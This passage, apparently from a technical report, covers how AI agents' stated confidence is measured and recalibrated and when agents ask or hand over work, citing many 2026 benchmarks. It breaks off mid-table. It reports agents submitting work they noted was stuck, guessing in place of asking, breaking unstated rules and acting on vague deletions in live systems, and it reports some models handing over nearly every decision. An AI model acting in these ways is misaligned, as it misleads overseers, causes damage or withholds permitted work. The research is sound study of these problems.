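A confidence score is worth collecting only if it adds to the information the software already has. Lin and colleagues, who measured dependence between steps, also had their agents state their chance of overall success at every step, and compared these estimates with those from a formula that used only the step number. They tested the agents on HotpotQA questions with a limit of six steps and ALFWorld household chores with a limit of 50.

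The table gives the average stated chance minus the actual success rate, early and late in the runs:

| Model and task | Runs that succeeded | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 66% | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | 72% | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, chores | 51% | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chores | 32% | +0.30 | +0.83 |

In all four cases the overconfidence was worst late in the run. A run that is still going near its limit is usually going badly, and the agents' estimates didn't account for this. Gemini's figure for late in the run is based on only 13 estimates, but the two sets of chores contain hundreds of long runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more questions correctly than the older Qwen model, but its calibration error was about twice as large.

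A single average hides this pattern. The Qwen model's calibration error on the questions was 0.125 over all steps, which combined estimates that were too low at the start with estimates that were too high at the end. A correction fitted to all the steps together reduced the error to 0.028, but the late estimates, which a company would rely on to stop a failing run, were still almost as inflated as before.

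On the chores, the step number alone predicted the outcome much better than the stated confidence did, because successful runs finished early and failing ones ran on towards the limit. For Qwen3.5-9B, the step number had an AUROC of 0.755 and the stated confidence 0.533. Llama's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.293, far below chance, so a monitor that trusted it would have done worse than one that ignored it. The AUROC was probably this low because Llama's estimates rose as runs went on, so the highest estimates came from long runs, most of which failed.

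On the questions, though, Gemini's stated confidence ranked its runs better than the step number did, because the runs were so short and similar that the step number was useless. For the Qwen model, the difference was too small to tell which was better. A company would have to run the same comparison on its own tasks before deciding that the agent's confidence is worth using.

Differences in run length can also make a confidence score look better than it is. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), another study of household chores in ALFWorld, a 7-billion-parameter model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.784 over all steps of 64 tasks when the model always chose the most likely next word. Yet before its first action the model gave exactly 50% on every task, so its confidence at that point didn't distinguish one task from another. The high AUROC is partly due to later steps,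 where a low estimate may reflect only that the run has gone on for a long time.

Lin and colleagues could also find the first mistake in each household run, because ALFWorld includes a planner that calculates how many actions are still needed to reach the goal. The first step that took the agent further from its goal came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth of the way through for Llama. The models reported about 85% confidence in their action at that step. In about 60% of these runs the agent later got back to where it had been, but only 10% of Qwen's and 8% of Llama's still succeeded, because recovering from the mistake had used up the steps.

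The accuracy of an agent's confidence also depends on what it is asked to predict. On the same chores, the agents were underconfident about their next action at every stage, but late in a run they were far too confident about the run as a whole. A developer who has checked one of these estimates can't assume the result holds for the other.

### Models released in 2026

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and a newer one might estimate its own abilities more accurately. In August 2026, Khaitan and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It gave a probability for each, then worked on them for about three weeks, using web search, computation and several instances in parallel. The researchers later removed 13 problems, mostly because someone had already solved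 them or the wording was faulty.

The model gave the remaining 87 an average chance of 61.7% and solved nine, or 10.3%:

| Stated chance | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model solved nine open problems, a remarkable mathematical result, but it forecast its successes poorly. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. Its AUROC was 0.714, better than any figure for a single estimate in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues. The model solved four (24%) of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with 7% of the rest. Its estimates could therefore help a mathematician with limited computing time choose which problems to try first, even though they implied about thirteen proofs from those 17 problems.

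The model often erred by reducing a conjecture to a simpler statement and counting that as nearly a proof, when the simpler statement was as hard to prove as the original. Its attempt at the problem to which it gave 90% confidence ended this way.

Part of the gap comes from how the list was made, since a model that searches for problems it expects to solve will tend to pick those whose difficulty it underestimates. The ranking is also uncertain because it depends on nine successes, several of which used closely related arguments.

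*Blind Spots* (2026) compares how well small and large models estimate their success on command-line tasks from the task description alone. The large open model GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points, and two models with 9 billion parameters were overconfident by 22 and 38 points. On a harder benchmark, all of them lowered their estimates, but by less than their success rates fell, so each gap grew by two or three points. Larger size seems to help on these tasks, but the results for ChatGPT and Gemini show that a strong model's estimates can still be far off on others.

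### Guessing and abstaining on factual questions

Developers choosing a model will find more published figures on guessing than on agents' forecasts. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs one of the best-known tests, in which models answer 3,000 factual questions and may decline. A right answer raises the score, a wrong one lowers it, and declining costs nothing. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the "hallucination rate" is

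$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}$$

This rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it fails to give a correct answer. It varies widely among leading models. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest rate, 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort gets 79% of the questions right and has a net score of 67, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% that it doesn't get right.

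A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model knows more, or that its answers are proportionally less likely to be wrong. Suppose one model gets 70 of 100 questions right, gets 18 wrong and declines 12. Its hallucination rate is 18/30, or 60%. Another gets 20 right, gets 3 wrong and declines 77, for a rate of 3/80, or about 4%. But 20% of the first model's answers are wrong, compared with 13% of the second's, a much smaller difference. Claude Fable 5.2 gets more of the facts right than any other model despite its high rate, while LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates at 8%.

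The test also measures a different skill from the one an agent needs. It records whether a model answers but collects no probabilities, so it can't be used to calculate calibration or AUROC, or to choose a threshold. Its factual questions concern what the model has already learned, whereas an agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from the information in front of it. When the invoice agent matches an $890 bill with the wrong month's transfer, it is choosing wrongly between two identical amounts, with no missing fact to notice. A model that declines to guess a date of birth may still make that mistake with complete confidence.

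### What coding benchmarks leave untested

Nearly all the detailed evidence on agents comes from programming, where hidden tests check whether the work is correct. No such test can show whether the invoice agent's e-mail to a supplier was a good idea. Kaddour and colleagues point out that success is also harder to define in web navigation, scientific analysis or writing, and that overconfidence may look different there.

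The difficulty of the benchmarks also affects the size of the gaps. An agent that succeeds on 22% of its tasks can overstate its chances by up to 78 points, while one that succeeds on 98% can overstate them by at most two. A company would normally give an agent routine work in which most results are right, so the threshold would have to catch rare errors, such as two bad ledger entries in a hundred. Tests in which two-thirds of the attempts fail provide little evidence of how well or badly an agent would do this.

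Mistakes in these experiments also have no consequences outside the test. The dollars in the contract game are imaginary, and a failed patch affects only a copy of the code. None of the experiments measures an agent's stated confidence before a payment or deletion it can't undo, when a company would most want a reliable number.

Barkan and colleagues also had no human results to compare with the models' on their coding tasks, because collecting them would have been too expensive. They cite work by Cash and colleagues in which models judged their own answers to trivia and drawing questions about as well as people judged theirs, or better. So a bookkeeper who takes over from the agent may be just as overconfident.

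## Methods for making confidence more reliable

An agent's stated confidence is usually too high and often barely distinguishes good work from bad. A record of checked results is enough to correct the overconfidence. Distinguishing good work from bad more reliably is harder, because it requires information that the stated number doesn't contain.

### Recalibration on past results

Suppose a bookkeeper checks 200 of the invoice agent's past proposals. Software groups them by stated confidence, and from then on it replaces each stated figure with the success rate of its group:

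| Stated confidence | Past proposals | Correct | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–69% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 70–79% | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| 80–89% | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| 90–100% | 80 | 72 | 90% |

With the stated figures and a threshold of 0.80, the agent would have acted alone on 140 of these proposals and got 23 wrong. With the corrected figures, only the last group passes, with eight errors in 80 proposals. Raising the threshold to 0.90 on the stated figures would have had the same effect, but the company can also use the corrected figures to estimate the error rate. It can't use them to identify which eight proposals are wrong. The last group's 90% accuracy is also an estimate, and with only 80 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 95%.

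*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) compares this method, called histogram binning, with several others. Isotonic regression merges neighbouring groups until the success rate never falls as the stated confidence rises. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b, which turns a stated confidence c into

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(a\ln\frac{c}{1-c}+b\right)}}$$

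With a = 0.5 and b = 0, a stated 80% becomes 67% and a stated 95% becomes 81%. But as long as b is 0 and a is positive, a figure above 50% stays above 50%, which is little use for a model that is nearly always confident and usually wrong. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), Gemma3-1B had a calibration error of 0.687 on one set of questions. Temperature scaling, which has no b, reduced it to 0.262, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030. Platt scaling still ranks the answers in the same order, so it can't raise the AUROC, which was only 0.63 to 0.66 for the largest models in the experiment.

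Recalibration needs few labelled results. *Pinocchio* (2026) presents a method for estimating whether another model's answers are right. Recalibrating the method with about 100 labelled answers cut its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.050 on kinds of questions left out of its training. Lin and colleagues recalibrated their agent's confidence on HotpotQA questions. Using 25 labelled runs improved calibration in about three-quarters of random splits, and using 200 did so in nearly all, but no sample size improved the ranking of runs by confidence.

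A low calibration error can be misleading, as the same team's household runs with Llama-3.1-8B show. Llama's confidence ranked its runs worse than chance, and isotonic regression can't reverse a ranking. Its best fit gave every step almost the same forecast of 11%, the average success rate. The calibration error fell from 0.650 to less than 0.001, but the forecasts no longer separated good runs from bad ones.

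### When the tasks or the model change

A correction describes one model on one mix of tasks. Ma, Schell and colleagues tested what happens when either changes, in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026). Their confidence score was the average probability that a model gave to the tokens of its final answer. They fitted corrections on school mathematics problems or on a harder set, and then moved them unchanged to the other set or to another model. With isotonic regression, the calibration error changed as follows:

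| Correction fitted on | Applied to | Change in calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, easier problems | Llama, harder problems | −0.209 |
| Llama, harder problems | Llama, easier problems | +0.189 |
| Llama, easier problems | Qwen, easier problems | −0.003 |
| Qwen, easier problems | Llama, easier problems | +0.458 |

Llama got 35% of the harder problems right and 82% of the easier ones, so a correction fitted on the harder set made its scores far too low on the easier set. The result in the last row is even worse. Qwen's scores were almost always very close to 1, so its correction probably treated Llama's slightly lower scores as signs of failure.

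The invoice agent could have the same problem when the company adds a supplier with a confusing invoice format or switches to a new model. The table would still give 90% for the top group even if the agent now got only 70% of those proposals right. A bookkeeper can detect this by checking a random sample from that group each month. In a sample of 40 proposals, four errors would be normal, but ten would be a reason to refit the correction.

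An accurate agent needs a larger sample of checked results. Ma, Schell and colleagues found that 50 examples already helped a lot, but the easier sets needed more for stable results, because a small sample of mostly right answers contains few confident mistakes. A single correction can also hide differences between kinds of work. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) therefore fits a separate Platt curve to each cluster of similar cases, so each curve needs its own checked results.

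### Predictors built from the whole run

To improve the ranking, a predictor needs more than the stated figure. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, used the probabilities that the model gave to its own tokens throughout a run. From these they calculated 48 features of four kinds:

- how the probabilities change from one step to the next
- how much they vary within a step
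- their values in the first and last steps
- the shape of the run, such as the number of steps and their length

A logistic model then turns the 48 features into a probability of success, using the same S-shaped curve that Platt scaling applies to a single input. One version keeps all the features, and another drops those that add little to the prediction.

The researchers trained it on up to 500 runs from each of eight benchmarks and always tested it on runs it hadn't seen. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether each run had succeeded, and agreed with human experts in 90% to 95% of the cases they checked. Here is the smaller version compared with the agent's stated confidence on simple factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science (GPQA) and very hard expert questions (HLE):

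| | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.454 | 0.656 |
| Calibration error, predictor | 0.068 | 0.102 | 0.031 |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.655 | 0.593 | 0.614 |
| AUROC, predictor | 0.752 | 0.706 | 0.644 |

The comparison of calibration errors favours the predictor, because it was trained on labelled runs while the stated confidence was uncorrected. On GPQA, temperature scaling alone reduced the calibration error of another simple score, the average token probability in the last step, from 0.424 to 0.139. AUROC gives a fairer comparison. It rose by about 0.1 on the first two benchmarks but by only 0.03 on HLE, where the predictor seems to have learned mainly the agent's low success rate.

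Results on new tasks were mixed. A predictor trained on SimpleQA worked as well on HotpotQA as one trained on HotpotQA itself. But when Zhang and colleagues trained a predictor on multiple-choice questions and applied it to HLE, its calibration error was 0.504, compared with 0.031 for one trained on HLE. Both had the same AUROC, so the transferred predictor ranked runs equally well even though its probabilities were inaccurate. A company could keep such a predictor and recalibrate its output on a few dozen of its own runs.

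The method also needs token probabilities, which some providers don't supply. Several of its features are available only after the run ends, so in this form it can be used to decide whether a person should check the finished ledger, but it can't stop a payment halfway through. The total length of a run, known only at the end, is especially informative. On the HotpotQA runs, Lin and colleagues found that adding it to the step number raised a simple predictor's AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645.

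### Rewarding an agent for honest forecasts

Ashutosh Hathidara took another approach in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* and trained the agent itself to state better figures. At each step, the model Qwen2.5-7B writes an action and its probability c that the whole run will succeed. When the run ends, the outcome Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and each step earns the Brier reward

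$$r = 1-(c-Y)^2$$

If the true chance of success is p, the average reward is

$$p\left[1-(1-c)^2\right]+(1-p)\left[1-c^2\right] = 1-p(1-p)-(c-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on c, and it is zero when c equals p, so stating the true chance gives the highest average reward. If the true chance is 60%, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.76, while stating 95% gives 0.64. Squaring the error is essential because, with a reward of 1 − |c − Y|, exaggerating would raise the average reward from 0.52 for stating 60% to 0.60 for stating 100%.

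Hathidara first trained the model on recorded runs in three simulated environments: the household chores of ALFWorld, the text adventures of TextWorld and the online shop of WebShop. The model had to reproduce the recorded action and state a confidence that matched the outcome. The table gives the AUROC of its confidence over all steps. It also shows how well the outcome could be predicted from depth (the step number) and the length of the model's output alone:

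| | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Confidence after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Depth and length alone | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Trained confidence, adjusted for depth and length | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |

In ALFWorld and TextWorld, two counts that any program can make predicted success better than the trained confidence. The last row shows that training still helped, since the untrained model's confidence was close to chance after the same adjustment. The WebShop result rests on only about 20 successful steps.

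A simpler signal, available before any training, is the average entropy of the model's tokens, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next words. Its AUROC was 0.741 in ALFWorld, higher than that of the trained confidence, but it was lower than the trained confidence in TextWorld and WebShop. Training reduced the entropy signal's AUROC to 0.660 in ALFWorld and to below chance in the other two environments. A company with access to token probabilities should therefore test them before paying for training.

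### Live training and the base rate

In the second experiment, the agent learned from its own attempts at ALFWorld chores, six per task. Training reinforced the attempts that did better than the group's average, both in success and in the reward for confidence. Across four versions of the reward, the calibration error fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. A control rewarded only for success and the right output format had an error of 0.429. None of the four versions made the agent noticeably worse at the chores.

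Most of this improvement may come from the agent becoming less confident overall. About 20% of the runs succeeded, but failed runs last longer, so only about 5% of all steps belonged to a successful run. The agent's average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. Hathidara notes that a constant forecast at the average success rate would have almost no calibration error. Such a forecast would have a Brier score of 0.044 to 0.054, depending on the version's success rate, and the trained agents' scores cover the same range.

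Two versions with the larger errors had an extra reward of 0.4c(1 − c), which kept the stated confidence c away from 0 and 1. With this term added to the plain Brier reward, an agent whose chance of success is p maximizes its expected reward by stating (p + 0.2)/1.4 instead of p, so an agent with no chance of success would state 14%. That probably explains much of the remaining error in the version that used the plain Brier reward.

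The first three steps provide better evidence because depth is almost uninformative that early. The AUROC of confidence in these steps rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, compared with 0.708 for the control. Among the 10% of these steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% before training to between 56% and 66% afterwards.

An agent's AUROC can rise because it recognises hard tasks or because it recognises attempts that are going wrong. To separate the two, Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. In this comparison, the AUROC was 0.606 before training and 0.585 to 0.661 after it, with no significant gain in any version. The comparisons used only 7 to 13 tasks, so they could have missed a moderate improvement. In TextWorld, the trained agent got better at distinguishing successful from failed attempts in the first three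 steps, but the control reached about the same level.

This kind of training could help the invoice agent report at the start that an invoice will be hard to match, so a bookkeeper can take it over. There is much less evidence that it would help the agent warn of a mistake on an invoice it normally handles well, such as the $890 one.

### Asking when several actions remain plausible

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee even if the confidence scores are poor. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. If someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter, the robot should ask which. A language model lists possible actions and gives each a probability. Software then removes the implausible actions. If one action is left, the robot does it,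 and if there are more, it asks a person.

The software sets the cut-off using past cases in which the right action is known. Suppose the company has 99 such cases and wants the right action to stay on the list 90% of the time. For each case, the software calculates 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right action. It sorts the 99 results and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.80. From then on, it keeps every action with a probability of at least 20% (1 − 0.80) on the list.

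The guarantee follows from counting. If a new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among them. The chance that it falls within the first 90 is therefore at least 90%. In general, for a permitted error rate ε,

$$\Pr(\text{right action is on the list}) \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

If the invoice agent assigns a 70% probability to the wrong transfer for the $890 bill and 28% to the right one, both stay on the list and the bookkeeper has to choose. If it assigns them 97% and 2%, only the wrong one stays and the agent acts on it. The guarantee limits such mistakes to 10% of all cases, but the rate may be higher among the most expensive cases or those in which the agent is most confident.

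The robots asked for a lot of help. In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly known preferences. With a target of 75%, it completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% without help, but it asked a question at 58% of the steps and in 92% of the trials. A simpler rule that used the model's raw probabilities needed help at 72% of the steps to plan equally well. When the model's confidence scores are weaker, the robot asks more questions rather than making more errors. In a set of kitchen tasks, GPT-3.5 favoured certain answer letters regardless of what the answers said, but it still met the target by asking for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for the main model.

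The method works only if new tasks come from the same source as the labelled ones, the person answers correctly, and the robot can carry out the chosen action. In the kitchen, 87% of the plans were right but only 76% of the tasks succeeded, because the robot sometimes failed to carry them out.

Agents pose a further problem because each action changes the situation in which they choose the next one. Ren and colleagues solved this by treating a whole sequence of steps as one case and scoring it by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct action in the sequence. Labelling 400 cases took them about four hours for simple tabletop tasks. The invoice agent's runs are longer, and its tasks change over time. Lin and colleagues still list guarantees for whole agent runs as an open problem.

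### Agreement between repeated runs

A developer can also run the agent several times and measure how often its choices agree, instead of relying on the confidence it states. If eight of ten attempts choose the same transfer, the agreement is 80%. Ren and colleagues tried this with 20 versions of the prompt, each containing different examples. It worked well when the target was modest, but it took 20 times as much computation. In some situations none of the versions chose the right action, so that action scored zero and no sensible cut-off could have kept it on the list.

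Checking for agreement therefore catches mistakes that vary between attempts but misses those that recur. The two identical $890 payments could mislead the invoice agent on every attempt. Using different models may not solve this, since the three coding models often agreed on a wrong forecast.

The number of model calls also grows with the length of the run, so five attempts at each of 40 steps take 200 calls. Repeating a whole run is a bigger problem if the agent sends e-mails or makes payments, because the second run starts from a changed situation and the supplier gets a second e-mail. The software should therefore collect several proposals for an action before carrying out any of them, or repeat the run on a copy of the ledger with the e-mail and payment tools switched off.

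### Checks from outside the agent

All of these methods except agreement need results that a person or program has already checked. If a program can run that check before an action takes effect, the company can use the check directly instead of training a predictor to guess its result.

Suppose 90% of the agent's ledger entries are right, and a program accepts every right entry and rejects 80% of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 entries, it accepts 900 right ones and 20 wrong ones, so an accepted entry has a 97.8% chance of being right. Used to rank entries, the pass-or-fail result has an AUROC of 0.90, higher than the trained confidence reached in any of the three environments. Such a program would include the check that no payment settles two invoices.

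A check covers only what its author thought of. A program's tests may miss a case that matters to users, and a ledger can balance even if an entry names the wrong supplier. A second model that reviews the work, like the one that looked for bugs, can examine more, but it produces another estimate, which also needs calibration.

Software can confirm the address and the amount in a refund request, but not whether asking for a refund is the right decision. For that, the company has to rely on a confidence score with a known record of errors or send the e-mail to a person first.

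## Tests of whether agents hand over at the right moment

A good confidence score prevents mistakes only if the agent or its software acts on it. The invoice agent's software does this, but in many agents the model decides whether to go ahead or ask. It may go ahead even when it detects that it could be wrong. Researchers have tested this decision by telling models how likely they are to be right, and by removing information a task needs.

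### Each model has its own threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, who proved the threshold formula, also measured how eight models behave. The tests used records of human choices: whether hotel guests cancelled, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers called a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. They reported a fifth set, moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, separately as a check. The models that took part handed over at least 68% of these dilemmas.

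Each prompt described a case and gave information on how predictable such cases are, for example that the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made a prediction, then chose between acting on it and handing the case to a person. Because the prompt supplied a probability, the model didn't have to judge its own ability, and the researchers could study the decision to hand over separately from that judgment.

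They plotted how often each model handed over at each level of accuracy and fitted a straight line. The accuracy at which the line crosses 50% is the model's implicit threshold:

| Family | Model | Implicit threshold | Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 9B | 56% | 397B | 81% |
| GPT-5 | nano | 91% | mini | 53% |
| Llama | 4 Maverick | 92% | 3.3 70B | above 100% |
| Mistral | Small 24B | 85% | Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% |

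A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would hand over most decisions even if it were always right. The figures are rough, since some models' real curves rise and fall. But the differences between models are large, and model size doesn't explain them. The larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini is much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

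The prompts didn't specify the cost of an error or a review, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But if an error costs four times as much as a review, the right threshold is 75%. GPT-5-mini would then act on many cases it should hand over, and GPT-5-nano would hand over many it should decide itself.

The researchers also left out the accuracy figure and used each model's handover rate to estimate the accuracy its decisions implied. Mixtral 8x7B behaved as if it were right 97% of the time, far above the actual averages of 75% to 80%, yet it was among the most cautious models. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy was about right on average, but 38 points too low on one group of loan cases and 27 points too high on one group of Wikipedia comments. A developer therefore has to measure a model's threshold for handing over as well as its confidence.

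### Stating the cost and training on the rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that a wrong action costs four times as much as a handover, and also let them reason at greater length. A decision counted as correct if the model handed over cases with an accuracy below 75% and acted on the rest:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
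| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone made Qwen's predictions more accurate, but the model also handed over less often, so its decisions were no better. To make better decisions, it needed to be given the cost as well as time to reason about it. Even with both, it got about one in five decisions wrong, although the prompt contained the two numbers needed for a very short calculation. The runs with extended reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, so their results are less certain than the others.

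Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on written examples of reading the accuracy from the prompt, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio and comparing the result with 1. The trained model made the right decision in 100% of cases with the standard wording, including on film ratings, which weren't in its training data.

Without the accuracy figure in the prompt, the share fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but with an invented accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. Even 84% overstates how well the model decides, because the test included cost ratios from 2 to 50. A model that assumes 80% accuracy will always act when an error costs twice as much as a review and always hand over when it costs ten times as much, and both choices are usually right. At a ratio of 4, where the decision depends on the actual accuracy, the model got only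 48% to 68% right, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

A real agent is normally in this second position, because nobody tells it the chance that its next ledger entry is right. Training taught the model to apply the rule, but not to estimate the probability it requires. A company could supply a success rate from its own checked results, but the agent would then treat all similar entries alike.

### Tasks with missing information

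An agent can also ask for a missing fact and keep control of the task, which Lin and colleagues distinguish from handing over the decision. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask for missing facts on 300 coding and database tasks. Each task had three to five necessary facts removed or obscured, such as how long a "quick" pit stop in a motor race may last. The agent could ask a simulated person, who answered only questions aimed at one of these gaps and called all others irrelevant.

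The table shows the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, the share of questions judged irrelevant, and the share of gaps that no relevant question covered:

| | Solved when told everything | Solved when it had to ask | Needless questions | Gaps left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 45% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 46% | 77% |
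| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 64% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 46% | 39% |
| **Coding** | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 44% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 48% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 53% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 74% | 65% |

The last column mostly measures guessing without asking, though some gaps may have stayed open because the agent's questions were too vague for the simulated person to accept. Success falls so steeply partly because an agent can't solve a task until it closes every gap. An agent with a 61% chance of closing each gap, independently of the others, closes all four in a typical task 14% of the time.

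Records of failed runs show that noticing a problem and asking about it are separate skills. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed, but in 45% of its failures in a category the researchers call alignment, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

Asking every question at the start wouldn't solve the problem, because many gaps become visible only once the work has begun. Claude found 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it could only read the task.

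Training can improve this behaviour. Trinh and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter model a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question and −0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, plus a final reward for the share of gaps it found. Under the first two rewards alone, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. Training on database tasks also improved the model's questions on coding tasks, and vice versa, which suggests it learned more than a list of typical gaps.

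### How much asking helps

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents benefit from asking the user questions, using 516 everyday tasks in simulated shopping, e-mail and music apps. Some requests were ambiguous, some were impossible as stated, and some required approval before the agent went ahead. GPT-5.5 completed 12.8% of the tasks when the simulated user refused to answer, 41.8% when it could ask, and 78.1% when it received all the information at the start. Asking therefore achieved at least 44% of the gain that came from having all the information at the start. The share may be higher, because the 41.8% excludes runs in which the agent completed the task without asking every expected question.

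In successful runs, 9% to 20% of the agents' questions were unnecessary. In failed runs, 53% to 60% were unnecessary, and the agents missed about 60% of the questions they should have asked. Harder tasks may cause both the poor questioning and the failures, so these figures don't prove that better questions would have prevented the failures. Some agents also got a useful answer and then forgot an earlier requirement.

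The benefit of being able to ask varies by model. In one coding test in *LHAW* (2026), another benchmark with incomplete instructions, the option to ask raised GPT-5.2's success rate by 22 percentage points to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest success rate without the option, at 79%, but did not improve with it.

### Which questions are worth asking

A fact can be missing without affecting the decision. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, separated useful facts from useless ones in 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or nurses. They defined the value of a hidden fact h as

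$$\Delta_h = \min_x \max\{\ell(x;\text{without } h),\ \ell(x;\text{with } h)\}$$

where ℓ is the loss from plan x, which is 0 for the best possible plan and 1 for one that can't be carried out. The formula finds the plan with the smallest worst-case loss when the agent doesn't know whether h is true. If one plan is best either way, the value is zero.

In one task, a sweet factory's records contain an outdated price for glucose syrup. The true price lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same, so the agent has no reason to ask about it. The true price of maltose changes the best recipe, so it is worth asking about.

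Many of the useful facts had a twin, a similar-sounding fact that didn't change the best plan. Three of the four models tested asked questions regularly. Before submitting their first plan, they learned 39% to 52% of the useful facts and 32% to 41% of the twins. On most of the large tasks, they were no more likely to learn a useful fact than a twin. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the four, asked about 11 questions per task on those tasks but learned only 37% of the useful facts. Across all 43 tasks, 58% of its first plans were impossible to carry out, although it planned almost perfectly when it had all the facts.

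Real conversations may be easier than the test in one respect, because a bookkeeper would probably answer "any other constraints?", which the test's rules didn't allow. They are harder in another respect. When 19 people played the person with the missing facts, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact needed to correct it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. Benchmarks that use such simulated users may therefore overestimate how quickly an agent recovers after a person rejects its work.

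### When a mistake would do more damage

According to the threshold formula, an agent should be more cautious when a mistake would do more harm. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, using vague instructions for maintaining software systems, such as deleting "the old" version of something when several versions fit that description. They ran five combinations of models and agent software on 2,208 prompts. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained and in 64.0% when it would have affected a shared or live system.

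Agents asked more often when it was unclear which object the user meant, but still far too rarely. When the user named the object clearly, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were correct and stayed within bounds, compared with 8.6% for the vaguest references. The models were fairly small or old, so stronger ones may do better.

The software around the model also matters. The same OpenAI model asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex program and in 10.5% of runs in another program, OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that a built-in tool for asking the user explains the difference.

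Agents are especially unlikely to ask what they are forbidden to do. Huang, Li and colleagues' *AM-Bench* (2026) covers five models and four agent programs. When the instructions left out a restriction, agents completed 77.5% of tasks, about the same share as with full instructions, but broke the missing rule in every completed run. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would have raised success by 24 points when the goal was missing, but by only 3 points when a restriction was. Agents get stuck when they don't know what to produce, but they can finish without noticing that a rule is missing. The company therefore has to enforce such rules in software.

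### Escalation to a stronger model

A stronger model can take over some difficult work without using a person's time. Under Shaikh's stopping rule, it takes over partway through an answer, as soon as the running estimate of the small model's success falls too low. The estimate comes from the probabilities the small model gives to its words, not from its self-reported confidence.

Besides the simulations, Shaikh tried a simplified version on 257 short programming tasks. A formula fitted to other tasks combined three running averages: how evenly the small model spread probability over possible next tokens, how likely it considered the token it chose, and how far its first choice was ahead of the second. The rule handed over whenever the estimate fell below 50%:

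| | Tasks solved | Tokens written, relative to the small model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 62.3% | 1.00 |
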